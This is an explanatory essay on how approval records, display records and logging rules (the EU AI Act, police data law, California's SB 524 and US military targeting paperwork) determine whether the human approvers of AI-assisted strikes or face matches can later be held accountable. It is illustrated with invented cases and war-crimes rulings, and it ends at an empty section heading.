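# Recording what human approvers saw: approval records and accountability for automated force

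## The careless approver and the approver denied the evidence

Armed forces, police and border agencies use software that proposes targets, names suspects or matches a face in a crowd to a photograph on file. In many of these uses, a person has to agree before anyone acts on the output. An approval record is the organisation's record of who agreed and when, and fuller versions also include what was on the screen and what the person opened. If a strike hits the wrong house or the police arrest the wrong man, a commander, court or inquiry has to decide whether the person who agreed was at fault, which depends largely on what that person knew or could have found out.

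### Two approvals, one log entry

In an invented case, two headquarters run the same targeting software, and the duty officer at each signs in under a shared account, "Officer A". One morning the software recommends a strike on a house it has classed as a weapons store, with a score of 91 out of 100. The classification is wrong because the weapons were removed weeks ago and two families have moved in. An analyst wrote a note about the families the previous evening.

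In one headquarters, the note reaches the targeting software, and a yellow banner under the picture of the house warns of possible civilian occupants. Lieutenant Hale approves anyway. In the other, the note stays in a database that the targeting software does not use and Lieutenant Okafor cannot access. Okafor sees the same picture and the same 91, but no banner, and also approves. Both headquarters record the same line, "approved, 10:42, Officer A".

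A reviewer who reads that line a year later learns only that somebody agreed, and when. A reviewer who treats the two officers alike will judge one of them wrongly. Clearing both would excuse Hale, who had a warning in front of him, while blaming both would fault Okafor over a note he could not have read.

Hale and Okafor are both *approvers*, people whose consent an organisation requires before it carries out a machine recommendation to use force or coercion. The line with the time comes from a *system log*, the automatic record of the software's inputs, outputs, times and versions. A better log would also include the score, the software version and the data sources, and a patient reviewer might work out from the sources that the two headquarters had different information. But even a log entry showing that the software issued a banner is weak evidence that the banner was visible when Hale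 pressed the button. He could have scrolled past it or had another window covering it.

The reviewer needs a *display record*, a record of what was on the approver's screen at the moment of approval, including scores, images and warnings. Anyone with display records from both headquarters can tell Hale's situation from Okafor's.

Okafor's case is still open, because his screen would have looked the same if the analyst had never written the note. To find out whether nobody knew about the families, or somebody knew and the information did not reach him, the reviewer has to look at the *evidence held*, which is the information the organisation possessed at the time of the approval, whether or not it reached the approver. This is easy to overlook because the evidence held is not part of the *approval record*, which is everything kept about one approval (the display record, what the approver opened,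 the decision, the time and the approver's identity). The analyst's note is in another database, perhaps under another unit's control, so even a flawless approval record for Okafor would not include it.

A *careless approver* had the evidence, or could easily have got it, but did not use it, while a *denied approver* did not receive the evidence and could not reasonably have obtained it. Okafor was a denied approver. Hale appears to have been a careless one, though a person can have a banner on their screen without taking it in.

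### Judging a commander on what he knew

Judges in war crimes cases have long treated this difference as a legal one, because they assess a military decision based on how the situation appeared to the person who made it. The standard authority is the Hostages case, in which an American military tribunal at Nuremberg tried a group of German generals. The United Nations War Crimes Commission's *The Hostages Trial* (1949) reprints the main passages of the judgment.

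One of the defendants, Lothar Rendulic, commanded the German mountain army that retreated from Finland into Norway in the autumn of 1944. His troops destroyed practically everything in the province of Finnmark, including houses, bridges, ports and telephone lines. The prosecution called this wanton destruction. Rendulic answered that he had expected a Soviet army to come after him and that, as things then looked to him, military necessity required the destruction. The Soviet forces did not follow on anything like the scale he had expected.

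The judges conceded that, in hindsight, one could well conclude that the destruction had not been necessary. But they held that they had to judge "the situation as it appeared to the defendant at the time". He knew that the Soviet forces had two or three land routes open to them and ships for landings behind his lines. He had just lost his four best divisions, about half the strength of his army. He had little information about Soviet intentions, and the cold and the short days made air reconnaissance almost impossible. The tribunal acquitted him on that charge, finding that on those facts he could honestly believe the destruction was urgently necessary, and that a mistaken conclusion was no crime so long as he had exercised judgment and considered the possibilities.

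The judges also needed some evidence that Rendulic's troops had expected an attack. They relied partly on the gun emplacements and foxholes the troops had dug to prepare for one, which were still visible in Finnmark. An officer who approves force by pressing a button leaves no such physical trace of what he believed, so the only evidence is what the organisation chose to record.

The same judgment contains a contrasting ruling on Field Marshal Wilhelm List, who commanded German forces in the occupied Balkans while they shot civilians in reprisal for partisan attacks. The Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for NMT 7* (1948) records List's claim that he did not know of many of the killings because he had been away from his headquarters when the reports came in. The judges rejected this and convicted him. They reasoned that reports to a commanding general are written for his benefit, and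 that if he does not read them, or does not ask for more when they are plainly inadequate, he has failed in his duty and cannot use that failure as a defence.

The two rulings are more consistent than they first appear, because weather and distance kept information from Rendulic, while List had his on paper in his own headquarters. Although the tribunal did not put it in these terms, it distinguished information a commander could not get from information he did not read. That distinction is very close to the one between the approver denied the evidence and the careless approver.

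Applying these rulings to Hale and Okafor requires some caution. The Rendulic ruling concerned the destruction of property, and the judges saw no evidence of deaths directly due to the evacuation of Finnmark. List was responsible for an entire occupied territory for months and had a staff to keep him informed, while an officer with one minute per recommendation has a much narrower job. List's conviction also did not depend on unread reports alone. He had distributed an order to shoot 100 prisoners for every German soldier killed, and the judges took his earlier opposition to that order as proof that he knew it was criminal.

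The reasoning in List's case about plainly inadequate reports is still useful. Suppose the picture on Okafor's screen was dated five weeks earlier. By that reasoning, Okafor should have asked for a newer one, and being unable to reach the analyst's note would not excuse him for failing to ask.

### The "reasonably well-informed person"

Half a century later, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) turned this standpoint into general tests. *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), its trial judgment against the Bosnian Serb general whose corps besieged Sarajevo, sets out a proportionality test for attacks on real military targets that also endanger civilians. An attack fails the test if "a reasonably well-informed person" in the attacker's position, making sensible use of the available information, could have foreseen civilian losses that were excessive relative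 to the military gain.

In the invented case, however, the target itself was wrong, so another passage of the judgment fits better. Under it, nobody may attack a normally civilian object, such as a house, when it is not reasonable to believe that the enemy is using it for military purposes. The judges again said that reasonableness depends on the circumstances of the person contemplating the attack and the information that person had. They stated the rule on attacking people in nearly the same way, and added that in case of doubt a person counts as a civilian.

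We therefore need to establish what information was available to an approver and whether the approver used it reasonably. Okafor's defence is that the note was not available to him. Hale did have a warning, and the problem is how he used it.

The tribunal's own summary of the case, ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), cites a declaration Germany made when it ratified Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out much of the protection of civilians in war. Germany declared that a decision-maker must be judged on all the information available to him at the relevant time, not on hindsight. Eight other states made similar declarations, and no party to the treaty objected. To apply that standard to an approval given at 10:42, a reviewer must be able to recover the information that was available at 10:42. An archive that shows only the current state of the databases is not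 enough, because analysts may have corrected them after the strike.

A careless approver is not necessarily a war criminal. The crime of attacking civilians requires that the attacker acted "wilfully", which the ICTY judges read to include recklessness but not mere negligence. A reckless attacker accepts the possibility of a bad result and goes ahead, while a negligent one does not have his mind on the result. The display record would be the same whether Hale was reckless or negligent. He was reckless if he read the banner, thought that families might well be inside and approved regardless. If he approved out of habit and never took the banner in, he was probably negligent, and any penalty would have to come from military discipline or national law.

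The judgment also requires the prosecution to show that the attacker "was aware or should have been aware" that the victims were civilians, and "should have been aware" sounds a lot like negligence. (The tribunal's summary gives only "was aware".) The extent of a merely inattentive approver's criminal liability is therefore less certain than it first appears from the tests.

Article 57 of the treaty also obliges those who plan or decide upon an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac 2023) lists this among the main obligations of people who use autonomous weapons, which select and strike targets without human intervention once activated. It reports that states agree these users need some knowledge of how the system works and how it will behave in its surroundings, but disagree about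 what kind of knowledge the law requires and how much. An approver is closer to the individual decision than such a user, so the duty presumably applies to the approver at least as strongly. Doing everything feasible can include telephoning the analyst. The duty can also extend beyond Okafor to whoever planned the strike and did have access to the note, so a finding that the approver was denied the evidence should lead to a second inquiry rather than end the matter.

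That second inquiry needs the names of the people involved. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) argue in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* that respecting the laws of war requires being able to trace the operation and effects of an autonomous weapon back to the humans responsible, because otherwise nobody can assess or impose responsibility for violations. A shared account called "Officer A" doesn't identify even the person who pressed the button, and it doesn't help anyone find whoever left the note where it was.

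### Evidence one click away

Hale and Okafor are the easy cases at opposite ends of the range. A harder case would be a third officer, Brandt, whose screen shows the picture, the 91 and a small tab marked "related notes (3)". The analyst's note is the third one in the tab. Brandt does not open the tab and approves at 10:42 without knowing that anyone lives in the house.

Brandt did nothing unreasonable at 10:42 itself, because he believed the house was a weapons store. Any blame has to come from a little earlier, when he could have opened the tab and did not. Philosophers call this culpable ignorance, and the classic treatment is Holly Smith's 1983 paper "Culpable Ignorance". Her cases combine an earlier failure by which a person leaves himself ignorant, which she calls the "benighting act", with a later act that is wrong but that he does not recognise as wrong. In her example, a doctor fails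 to read the medical journal that would have warned him, and later injures a premature baby with too much oxygen.

The first question about Brandt is how far he can be blamed for the earlier failure to open the notes tab. Opening it takes one click, but if every recommendation comes with a notes tab, the notes are nearly always routine, and Brandt has forty seconds and a queue of other targets, then checking them all may be more than anyone could do. In that case he is closer to Okafor than to Hale. If he had ten minutes and standing orders to read the notes, he is closer to List. The number of clicks needed to reach the evidence is a poor guide to what his superiors could fairly expect of him. He also may not have known that the tab mattered, and that may be the fault of whoever trained him.

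If Brandt should have opened the tab, a harder question is how far the blame goes. Suppose a colleague skipped the same tab that morning for the same reason, but on a different target, where the notes contained nothing important. If blame stops at the omission, the two officers are equally at fault, and the deaths don't add to Brandt's blame. If blame extends to what he did in ignorance, Brandt is far more at fault, though only luck separates him from his colleague. Smith's paper set out this problem, and philosophers have not settled it. Reviewers face it whenever they punish unread warnings only when someone dies.

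An approval record that notes what the approver opened would show that Brandt did not open the tab, and the stored evidence would show what the tab contained. Neither would show why he didn't open it. He may have forgotten, run out of time, or suspected what the notes contained and preferred not to look. The last possibility comes close to the recklessness that the ICTY judges counted as wilful.

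Views differ on what approval records can do. One view is that a recording of the approver's screen, sealed so that anyone can detect later tampering, makes it possible to prove that a human was in control. A second is that records help only if their designers start from the questions reviewers will ask, so that different kinds of fault leave different patterns in the files. The third is that such records mostly serve to put the blame on the approver.

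## What European and police rules require to be recorded

The records available to a reviewer depend first on what the law required the organisation to keep. The main law in the European Union is the AI Act of 2024, which sets logging duties for "high-risk" AI systems, including many used by police and border agencies. It does not cover Hale and Okafor, because Article 2(3) excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and armed forces have their own documentation. The exclusion does not apply to a detective who arrests someone because of a face match.

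The logging duties do not bind anyone yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometrics, law enforcement and migration. A system already on the market by that date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply regardless. The Act as first passed gave them until August 2030. The core requirements are unchanged, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

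### The logging clauses

Article 12(1) requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" (European Commission, *Article 12*). This rule governs how companies build the system and does not specify which events matter.

Article 12(2) narrows that down by purpose. The system must be able to record events relevant to three things:

- spotting situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it
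- "post-market monitoring", meaning the follow-up that the provider (the company that develops or sells the system) carries out once customers are using it
- monitoring by the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, of how it operates

None of these purposes is to judge the person who approved an output. The deployer's monitoring comes closest, but the record-keeping guide from Spain's AI regulator (AESIA, 2025) links it to noticing serious incidents, telling the provider and stopping the system. Post-market monitoring is also weaker for police than for other users, because Article 72(2), which the guide reprints, exempts law enforcement authorities' sensitive operational data from what the provider must collect.

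Article 12(3) is more specific, but it applies only to remote biometric identification, which means recognising people by their face or other bodily features without their active involvement. For these systems the log must contain at least four items:

- the start and end date and time of each use
- the reference database against which the system checked the input
- the input data for which the search led to a match
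- the identity of the people involved in verifying the result

The last item refers to Article 14(5), under which nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. This rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A police force in a country that uses the exception may therefore have only one verifier to name. Whether the log must name even that person is debatable, because the last item covers verification "as referred to in Article 14(5)". The sensible reading is that the log must still name the first verifier, since the exception only removes the need for a second.

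Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless EU or national law provides otherwise. If a police force runs the software on its own servers, the duty falls mostly on the force. If the vendor hosts it, the force and the vendor may have to work out who controls which files.

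### One face match and its log

Suppose a man robs a jeweller and a camera in the shop records his face. Detective Weiss uploads a frame from the video to facial recognition software, which compares it with the force's custody photographs and returns five candidates. The first, Adler, has a similarity score of 0.84, and the second has 0.83. Above the list is a warning that the face is partly turned away and the image quality is low. Weiss and her colleague Duarte both confirm Adler as the match, and the police arrest him. But Adler was 300 kilometres away during the robbery, and the robber was the second candidate.

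A log with the four required items would read roughly "used from 14:02 to 14:31; custody database; frame from the shop; verified by Weiss and Duarte". This is better than "approved, 10:42, Officer A" because it names two real people and keeps the picture they started from.

Now suppose that a neighbouring force has the same software, but its administrators have set it to show only the top candidate, without a score or warning. Two of its detectives run the same search and also confirm Adler. Weiss and Duarte look careless, because they saw a near tie and a warning about the image. The neighbouring detectives may be denied approvers, depending on whether they could have asked for the full list. A reviewer could not tell the two pairs apart from the four items, because the logs are identical except for the names and times.

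The list omits nearly everything on the output side. The third item covers *input* data, so the log must keep the frame from the shop but not the custody photograph that the software put beside it. Read literally, the list doesn't require the log to identify the person the software returned, though the arrest file presumably will. It also omits the similarity score and the other four candidates.

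Article 12 is less clear about unsuccessful searches. Suppose Weiss had first tried two other frames, one that returned nobody and one that returned a man she dismissed because he was far too old. The third item does not cover the first search, because it did not lead to a match. Whether it covers the second depends on whether "match" means what the software returned or what the officers accepted, which Article 12 leaves unclear. A reviewer would want to know about both searches, because a match on the third attempt is weaker evidence than a match on the first.

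The times are also less informative than they look. A draft European standard on logging, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, defines "operational use" as the continuous period during which the system is active and performing biometric identification. If the log records that period, Weiss's 29 minutes are the length of a session, and she could have spent either twenty minutes or four seconds of it comparing Adler's face with the frame.

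None of the four items records the screen layout, such as whether the second candidate appeared next to Adler or only after scrolling. The two verifiers' names also do not show that they worked separately, as Article 14(5) requires. Duarte may have examined the images afresh, or he may have seen that Weiss had already ticked the box.

### Whether "traceability" fills the gap

The four items are only a minimum. Article 12(2) also requires logging to ensure a level of "traceability" of the system's functioning that is appropriate to its purpose. One could argue that this general duty already covers the missing material. A face-matching system exists to produce candidates and scores, and its performance would be hard to monitor without keeping them. For example, a log of inputs alone would not reveal that the software had begun to return near ties for every poor image.

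That argument is fairly strong for the score and reasonably good for the candidate list. It is weaker for what appeared on the approver's screen, because the traceability requirement covers the functioning of the system. In the context of Article 12, the CEN draft defines traceability as the ability to reconstruct from the logs how the system was functioning, in enough detail for a public authority or the provider to verify that it matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The software in both invented forces may have passed that test, and it would still be unclear what the detectives saw.

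If the log recorded the software version and display settings, an engineer could later run the same frame through the same version to see what the screen would normally have shown. That might well be enough to distinguish Weiss's force from its neighbour, because the difference between them was a setting. It would still not prove what was visible when Weiss clicked, and it would fail if the custody database had since changed, because the second item requires the log to identify the database but does not expressly require a copy of it from that day.

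### The draft standards and the Spanish guide

Two technical standards are meant to give engineers instructions for implementing Article 12. EN 18229-1, the European standard from CEN, is written for the Act. Its draft refers to ISO/IEC 24970, the international standard on AI logging, for much of the technical content.

The international draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), comes closest to a record of what the approver saw. It says AI logs can include outputs, such as classifications and recommendations, and decisions made "through human-in-the-loop mechanisms", such as the approval of a transaction. Log entries can also record that a user overrode the system, and the draft gives screenshots as an example of a free-form entry.

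But these passages use "can", which in standards marks a possibility, rather than "shall", which marks a requirement. The draft does require the system to log events "in relation to inputs or outputs", including events that its human controllers cause or observe, and it requires designers to choose the relevant events according to risk. A provider that considers a misread screen a serious risk would therefore log a good deal about the screen, but one concerned mainly with software failures could log very little about it and still follow the method. That provider would still have to justify its criteria for logging events in the technical documentation, and specify any interaction with human controllers there.

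According to the summary of the same draft in *EU AI Act* (2025), by the German engineering association VDE, interventions by users or operators are one of three triggers for logging. However, the information that logs must capture is mostly error codes, failed operations, retries and recovery steps, along with times, component identifiers and, where privacy permits, user identities. The arrest of Adler would produce no error code, because the software worked as designed and two people clicked "confirm".

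The European draft of May 2026 has a separate clause for each of the four items in Article 12(3), including one on the people involved in review. It covers only logging, whereas in December 2025 the Spanish guide still listed EN 18229-1 under the title "Logging, Transparency and Human Oversight". DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists human oversight as a separate draft, EN 18229-3, open for comment until 7 October 2026. A record of the approver's screen concerns both logging and human oversight, so there is some risk that each group of drafters will leave it to the other.

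Neither logging standard was final in June 2026, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). The international one had just reached the final-draft stage, and the European one had gone out for public enquiry on 28 May. The catalogue entry for the European draft gives a publication date of 30 May 2027, about six months before the duties apply. Comments from the enquiry may not improve the first edition much, because CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies, decided to speed up the AI standards by skipping the formal vote after a positive enquiry and leaving the comments for the next version. Even after publication, companies that follow a standard are legally presumed to comply with the Act only once the European Commission has reviewed the standard and its reference has appeared in the EU's Official Journal, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

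AESIA's guide is available now but is not binding. Its example log for a face recognition system contains the Act's four items and an important addition, the result: the person identified, whether there was a match, the confidence level, and any errors or anomalies. The log also includes the camera, the place, the purpose of the identification and any software updates. It gives the date and time of *each identification*, which is much more useful to a reviewer than the length of a session.

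From such a log, a reviewer would know that Adler's score was 0.84, but not that the runner-up's was 0.83, the figure that should have made Weiss hesitate. The guide's general list of useful log contents covers more, since it includes "any additional information generated by the system" and alerts such as warnings of input errors. A log that followed that list would probably record the warning about image quality, but not whether it was visible on the detectives' screens.

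The guide's face recognition example concerns employees clocking in at work, which is very different from picking a robbery suspect. For a system that helps decide promotions, the guide suggests recording the assessors' comments and the justification for each decision. Oddly, its suggested record for a face match includes the human's name but not their reasons.

### Two rules from outside the AI Act

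European police have had a separate logging duty since 2018 under Article 25 of the Law Enforcement Directive, the EU's data protection law for police and criminal justice authorities. It requires logs of at least six operations on personal data in automated systems: collection, alteration, consultation, disclosure, combination and erasure. Logs of consultation and disclosure must make it possible to establish the justification, date and time and, as far as possible, who consulted or disclosed the data.

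The Directive's consultation log is meant to catch officers who look people up without good reason, but it could also help in Adler's case. If the second candidate's custody record was a separate file that Weiss had to open, the log should show whether she did. Article 12(3) does not require a record of what the approver opened. However, the Directive's log would not preserve what the file contained. It is also less clear what the log would show if all five candidates appeared on one screen, since one search might produce a single entry or an entry for each person.

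The Directive also allows these logs to be used only to check that the processing was lawful, for self-monitoring, to ensure data integrity and security, and for criminal proceedings. Its recitals count internal disciplinary proceedings as self-monitoring, so Weiss's superiors could use the log against her. The permitted uses do not include civil claims, such as one Adler might bring.

California's SB 524, passed in 2025, covers police reports written with the help of AI. Some officers now use software that drafts a report from their body camera audio. The law requires the report to disclose the use of AI, and the officer must sign to confirm that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true. The police agency must keep the software's first draft for as long as it keeps the official report. It must also keep an audit trail that identifies the person who used the AI and any video or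 audio used to make the draft.

Keeping the draft preserves the software's output as the officer received it. Suppose a suspect reached for a knife according to the draft, the footage shows no such thing, and the signed report repeats the claim. A reviewer can then establish that the software introduced the error and the officer let it through. If the knife appears only in the signed report, the officer added it. The footage matters just as much, because the officer could have checked the draft against it. An officer who had access to the footage and time to watch it has a much weaker claim to have been misled by the draft.

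| | AI Act, Article 12(3) | Directive, Article 25 | California's SB 524 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | remote biometric identification | police databases generally | AI-drafted police reports |
| People named | those who verified the result | whoever consulted or disclosed the data, as far as possible | whoever used the AI |
| What went into the machine | the input that led to a match | not required | any footage used |
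| What the machine gave the human | not on the list | not required | the first draft |
| What was on the screen | not on the list | not required | not required beyond the draft |
| Minimum period | six months, unless other law differs | none set | as long as the official report |

Of the three, only California's SB 524 expressly requires keeping what the machine gave the human. This is also the easiest case, because a draft report is one piece of text, and for most purposes saving the text records what the officer saw. A list of faces with scores, warnings and a scroll bar is harder to save in a form that shows what the officer saw. SB 524 doesn't cover face matches, so a detective in California could have a complete record of how the AI wrote up an arrest but no equivalent record, under that law, of the match that led to it.

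### Keeping records and deleting data

A complete record would help Adler but intrude on the other four candidates, which is a good reason not to keep everything. These candidates are people with custody photographs, and at least three of them had nothing to do with the robbery. The record would still store their faces in a file about it, ranked by how much they resemble the robber. European data protection law generally requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it when they no longer need it.

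South Wales Police's use of live facial recognition shows how far deletion can go. In 2017, the force began using cameras in public places to compare passing faces with a watchlist. The Court of Appeal described the force's retention rules in the *Bridges* case in 2020. The system immediately and automatically deleted the image and biometric data of anyone who did not match, and kept the data associated with a match for up to 24 hours. The force kept the camera footage for 31 days.

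Those periods protect the thousands of people who merely walked past, but they are very short for a reviewer. Someone who complained two weeks after a wrongful stop would find the footage and perhaps an officer's notes, but the system would no longer hold the match. The force could run the footage through the software again, though only with whatever version and watchlist it had by then. After 31 days the footage would be gone as well. (Britain is outside the EU, so the AI Act would not extend these periods.)

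The Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months. Articles 19 and 26(6) both give way to other laws, "in particular" EU data protection law, without explaining how to weigh a reviewer's needs against a bystander's. Six months is short compared with the time that complaints and court cases can take. The CEN draft would extend the period for systems that can contribute to irreversible harm, whose logs would have to be kept until the harm can be identified and attributed. A death would clearly qualify, but whether a night in a cell does would depend on how a provider reads "irreversible".

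AESIA adds two safeguards: every destruction of records must be authorised and documented, and records involved in legal proceedings must be kept until their deletion is authorised. The second safeguard helps people like Adler, whose arrest starts proceedings almost at once. It does little for a woman whom officers stop in the street after a false match, question for ten minutes and release. She may never learn that a machine picked her out, so she has no reason to complain before the records expire.

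As a compromise, the police could keep each candidate's reference number, rank and score, along with any warnings, and delete the photographs of those they ruled out. These records would still show that Weiss had a near tie in front of her, and they would store far less about the other candidates. However, the reviewer could no longer see how alike the faces were. If the second candidate had a beard and the robber did not, Weiss had a reason to prefer Adler that the scores would not show.

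## What armed forces record when a strike is approved

Because the AI Act excludes military systems, anyone reviewing Hale's and Okafor's approvals would depend on the records their own armed forces keep. The United States has published enough of its targeting rules for a reader to follow a planned strike through much of its paperwork. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JTS Student Guide*, a training manual, sets out the six-phase cycle that US forces use. Staff develop the target in the second phase, and in the third they analyse which weapons or other means would suit it, so most of the file exists before the commander decides in the fourth.

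The rules for that file are in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016). The document is marked "For Official Use Only", a label for unclassified material that the Pentagon does not routinely publish. Aftergood's *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (2016) describes it as "newly disclosed" in November 2016. The standards are now ten years old, so the names of databases and forms may have changed.

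### The file on the target

Suppose Okafor's headquarters were American and his staff had planned the strike on the house days ahead. The house would have an entry in the Modernized Integrated Database, the national repository for finished intelligence. A "targeteer", an analyst who specialises in preparing targets, would have overall responsibility for preparing this one. But for buildings, a "responsible producer", an intelligence organisation assigned to the subject, controls the general intelligence in the entry. So if the targeteer learns that the weapons have left the house, he has to send the producer a request to change the entry.

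Evidence can also fail to reach an approver because a request to change the entry is still waiting. If the request went in at six in the evening and the producer had not dealt with it by 10:42 the next morning, the entry would still describe a weapons store. The waiting request would show a reviewer that the organisation had the information but had not yet updated the entry, provided the database kept old requests with their times. Such delays are most likely when they matter most, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff expect that the producers' work may stop or slow down in a crisis.

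The products of this work go into an electronic target folder, which the command responsible for the region normally produces. It holds the database text, maps and pictures, the sources, the objectives the strike is meant to serve and the suggested weapons. Staff must also add intelligence that does not fit into the database, such as drone video and reports from units in the field, so that "all intelligence used in target development is maintained in the record".

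This rule is demanding, and a folder that followed it would give a reviewer far more information than "approved, 10:42, Officer A". However, the rule applies only to intelligence that someone *used*. The analyst's note about the two families could be missing from Okafor's folder because no targeteer read it. A reviewer who found no note there could conclude that the targeteers had not relied on one, but would have to search elsewhere to find out whether one existed. A note in Hale's folder would not show that he saw it either, since a busy commander presumably works from a briefing or summary screen that someone has prepared from the folder.

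The folder's heading gives the date staff first produced it, the date they last updated it and, if someone has checked that the material is still current, a "revalidated" date. In deliberate planning, staff must revalidate target graphics every five years, or sooner if other rules or operational needs require it. In a crisis, they must revalidate them as quickly as possible before operations begin. Okafor's five-week-old picture could therefore have complied with the rules, which would help him if a reviewer asked why he had not demanded a newer one.

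Staff also keep adding to the folder after the strike, because it has a section for assessing the damage. A heading that gives only the first and latest dates does not show what the folder held at 10:42.

The collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm to civilians and civilian property near the target, is part of the last stage of preparing a target. For a building, staff must identify the nearest civilian concern within a set radius and give its distance and direction. They then record the estimate in the database and on a separate graphic. If there is no civilian concern within the radius, staff must state that in the folder. This rule is useful to a reviewer because an empty field could otherwise mean either that staff found nothing or that nobody looked.

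Even a careful estimate depends on the description of the target. If the file describes the house as an unoccupied weapons store, staff may measure the distance to the neighbours correctly but leave out the two families inside, and an approver who read the estimate closely would have no reason to hesitate.

### From legal advice to the weapon's release

Published information about legal review is less detailed. US Africa Command has separate approval processes for "deliberate" and "defensive" airstrikes, according to The Hill. Military lawyers must review the deliberate strikes and determine whether the people targeted are legal combatants. If the lawyer writes down the facts behind the advice, a reviewer gets a second account of what people in the headquarters knew. A lawyer's memo that mentioned the families would make it hard for Hale to argue that the warning had never got beyond the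 software, but a log entry reading "legal concurs" would not show whether it had.

The closest US term for the approver of a strike is "target engagement authority". *Support to Unit Level Targeting* (June 2026), a public US Air Force instruction, allows targeteers at a flying unit to adjust the weapon that higher headquarters chose. They must pass the change to the target engagement authority for validation before the mission.

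One strike can involve two decisions. Suppose a commander approves a small bomb because the nearest occupied house is outside its radius, and the unit later proposes a larger bomb whose radius includes that house. If only the record of the first approval survives, a reviewer cannot tell whether the commander saw the estimate for the bomb that the aircraft dropped.

A unit's targeteers prepare target folders or packages to brief mission planners and aircrew, so the pilot may have seen a different selection of the evidence from the commander. After the mission, targeteers can review the weapon system video for a first damage assessment and help complete the mission report. Because staff select this footage to assess damage, it may not be what the approver watched before the strike. The US Air Force requires units to keep and dispose of the resulting records under its general records schedule.

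Strike logs, live video and chat messages are also important. The table's descriptions of them are inferences from how operations centres commonly work, as the last column indicates.

| Record | Who makes it, and when | What it shows about the approver | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database entry | intelligence producers and targeteers, before the strike | nothing directly; it shows what was on file | published |
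| Target folder | the responsible command, before and after the strike | what the staff used, which the approver may not have read | published |
| Collateral damage estimate | targeting staff, late in preparing the target | which estimate was on file | published |
| Legal advice | a military lawyer, before a deliberate strike | which facts the lawyer had, if written down | review reported; form inferred |
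| Approval | the target engagement authority or an assistant, at the decision | that somebody agreed, and when | role published; form inferred |
| Strike log | duty staff, during the operation | the order of events, with times and perhaps names | inferred |
| Sensor video | the aircraft or drone, before and during the strike | what the camera filmed, which may or may not have been on the approver's screen | use in folders published; live viewing inferred |
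| Chat messages | crews, analysts and headquarters staff, during the operation | what others sent, and anything the approver answered | inferred |

### Targets that appear during operations

When a target appears during an operation, there may be no time to compile a folder. Suppose a drone crew sees two men carrying long crates from a house to a van at 10:30, and software labels the crates as rockets with a score of 91. The van may leave within minutes. US forces call the process for such cases dynamic targeting. ALSSA's joint manual for the armed services, *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022), has restricted distribution, so what follows is again partly inference.

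The reviewer of such a strike would have the video, the log, the chat and perhaps recordings of voice calls. If the commander watched the video live while deciding, the saved copy could come closer to a display record than a folder would. But the headquarters may have received a poorer picture than the drone crew. The software may also have drawn its label over the picture on the commander's screen, while the archive kept only the plain video. The reviewer would then see two men with crates and might not understand why anyone thought the crates were rockets.

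If an analyst types "possible children at north door" in chat at 10:39, the saved message proves that the warning existed and who sent it, but not that the commander had that chat room open or that a colleague read the message out. If the commander answered "how many?", a reviewer would know that the warning had got through. That reply is better evidence of what the commander took in than a picture of the screen. A bare "copy" is weaker evidence, since people type it out of habit.

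Legal review of a fast strike may be quicker or missing. US Africa Command uses defensive strikes when American or designated partner forces are in imminent danger, and the requirement for lawyers to determine who is a legal combatant applies to deliberate strikes. A strike on a target that has just appeared is not always defensive. A reviewer must judge the commander of a fast strike from fewer records, and should not treat a missing folder as carelessness if there was no time to make one.

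### Directive 3000.09 and the "traceable" principle

None of the paperwork described so far is specific to AI. The main US policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to ensure that their design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Those who authorise or operate such weapons must use appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement, as Garamone reported in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023).

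These duties concern design and conduct, and a force could meet both without keeping any evidence of how a particular strike was approved. For example, a system could show the officer a clear warning and give him ten minutes to think, but save only the time he clicked to approve. Nobody could later establish whether he had exercised judgment.

The "traceable" principle, one of five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in February 2020, comes closer to record-keeping. Under it, relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, and its methods, data sources and documentation should be auditable. Like the AI Act's traceability duty, it concerns how the software works more than what was on Hale's screen.

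An audit function in the targeting software could close part of the gap. The Maven Smart System is the Pentagon's AI software for finding and managing targets. If it logs what each user opens, a reviewer could check whether an officer in Brandt's position had opened the notes tab. It would be reasonable to expect such a log in Maven, but this is an inference from the fact that software for sensitive data often has one.

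The directive is also due to change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the secretary of defense to update it within 90 days and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026). The update, due by early September, was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* called for tighter definitions.

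The definitions matter here because most people picture an autonomous weapon as a drone or missile, whereas Hale and Okafor used software that recommended a target for somebody else to hit. CSIS argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system too. If the Pentagon agreed, such software would come more clearly under the directive's requirements on human judgment, but the directive would not require anyone to record approvals unless its drafters added that rule.

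### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

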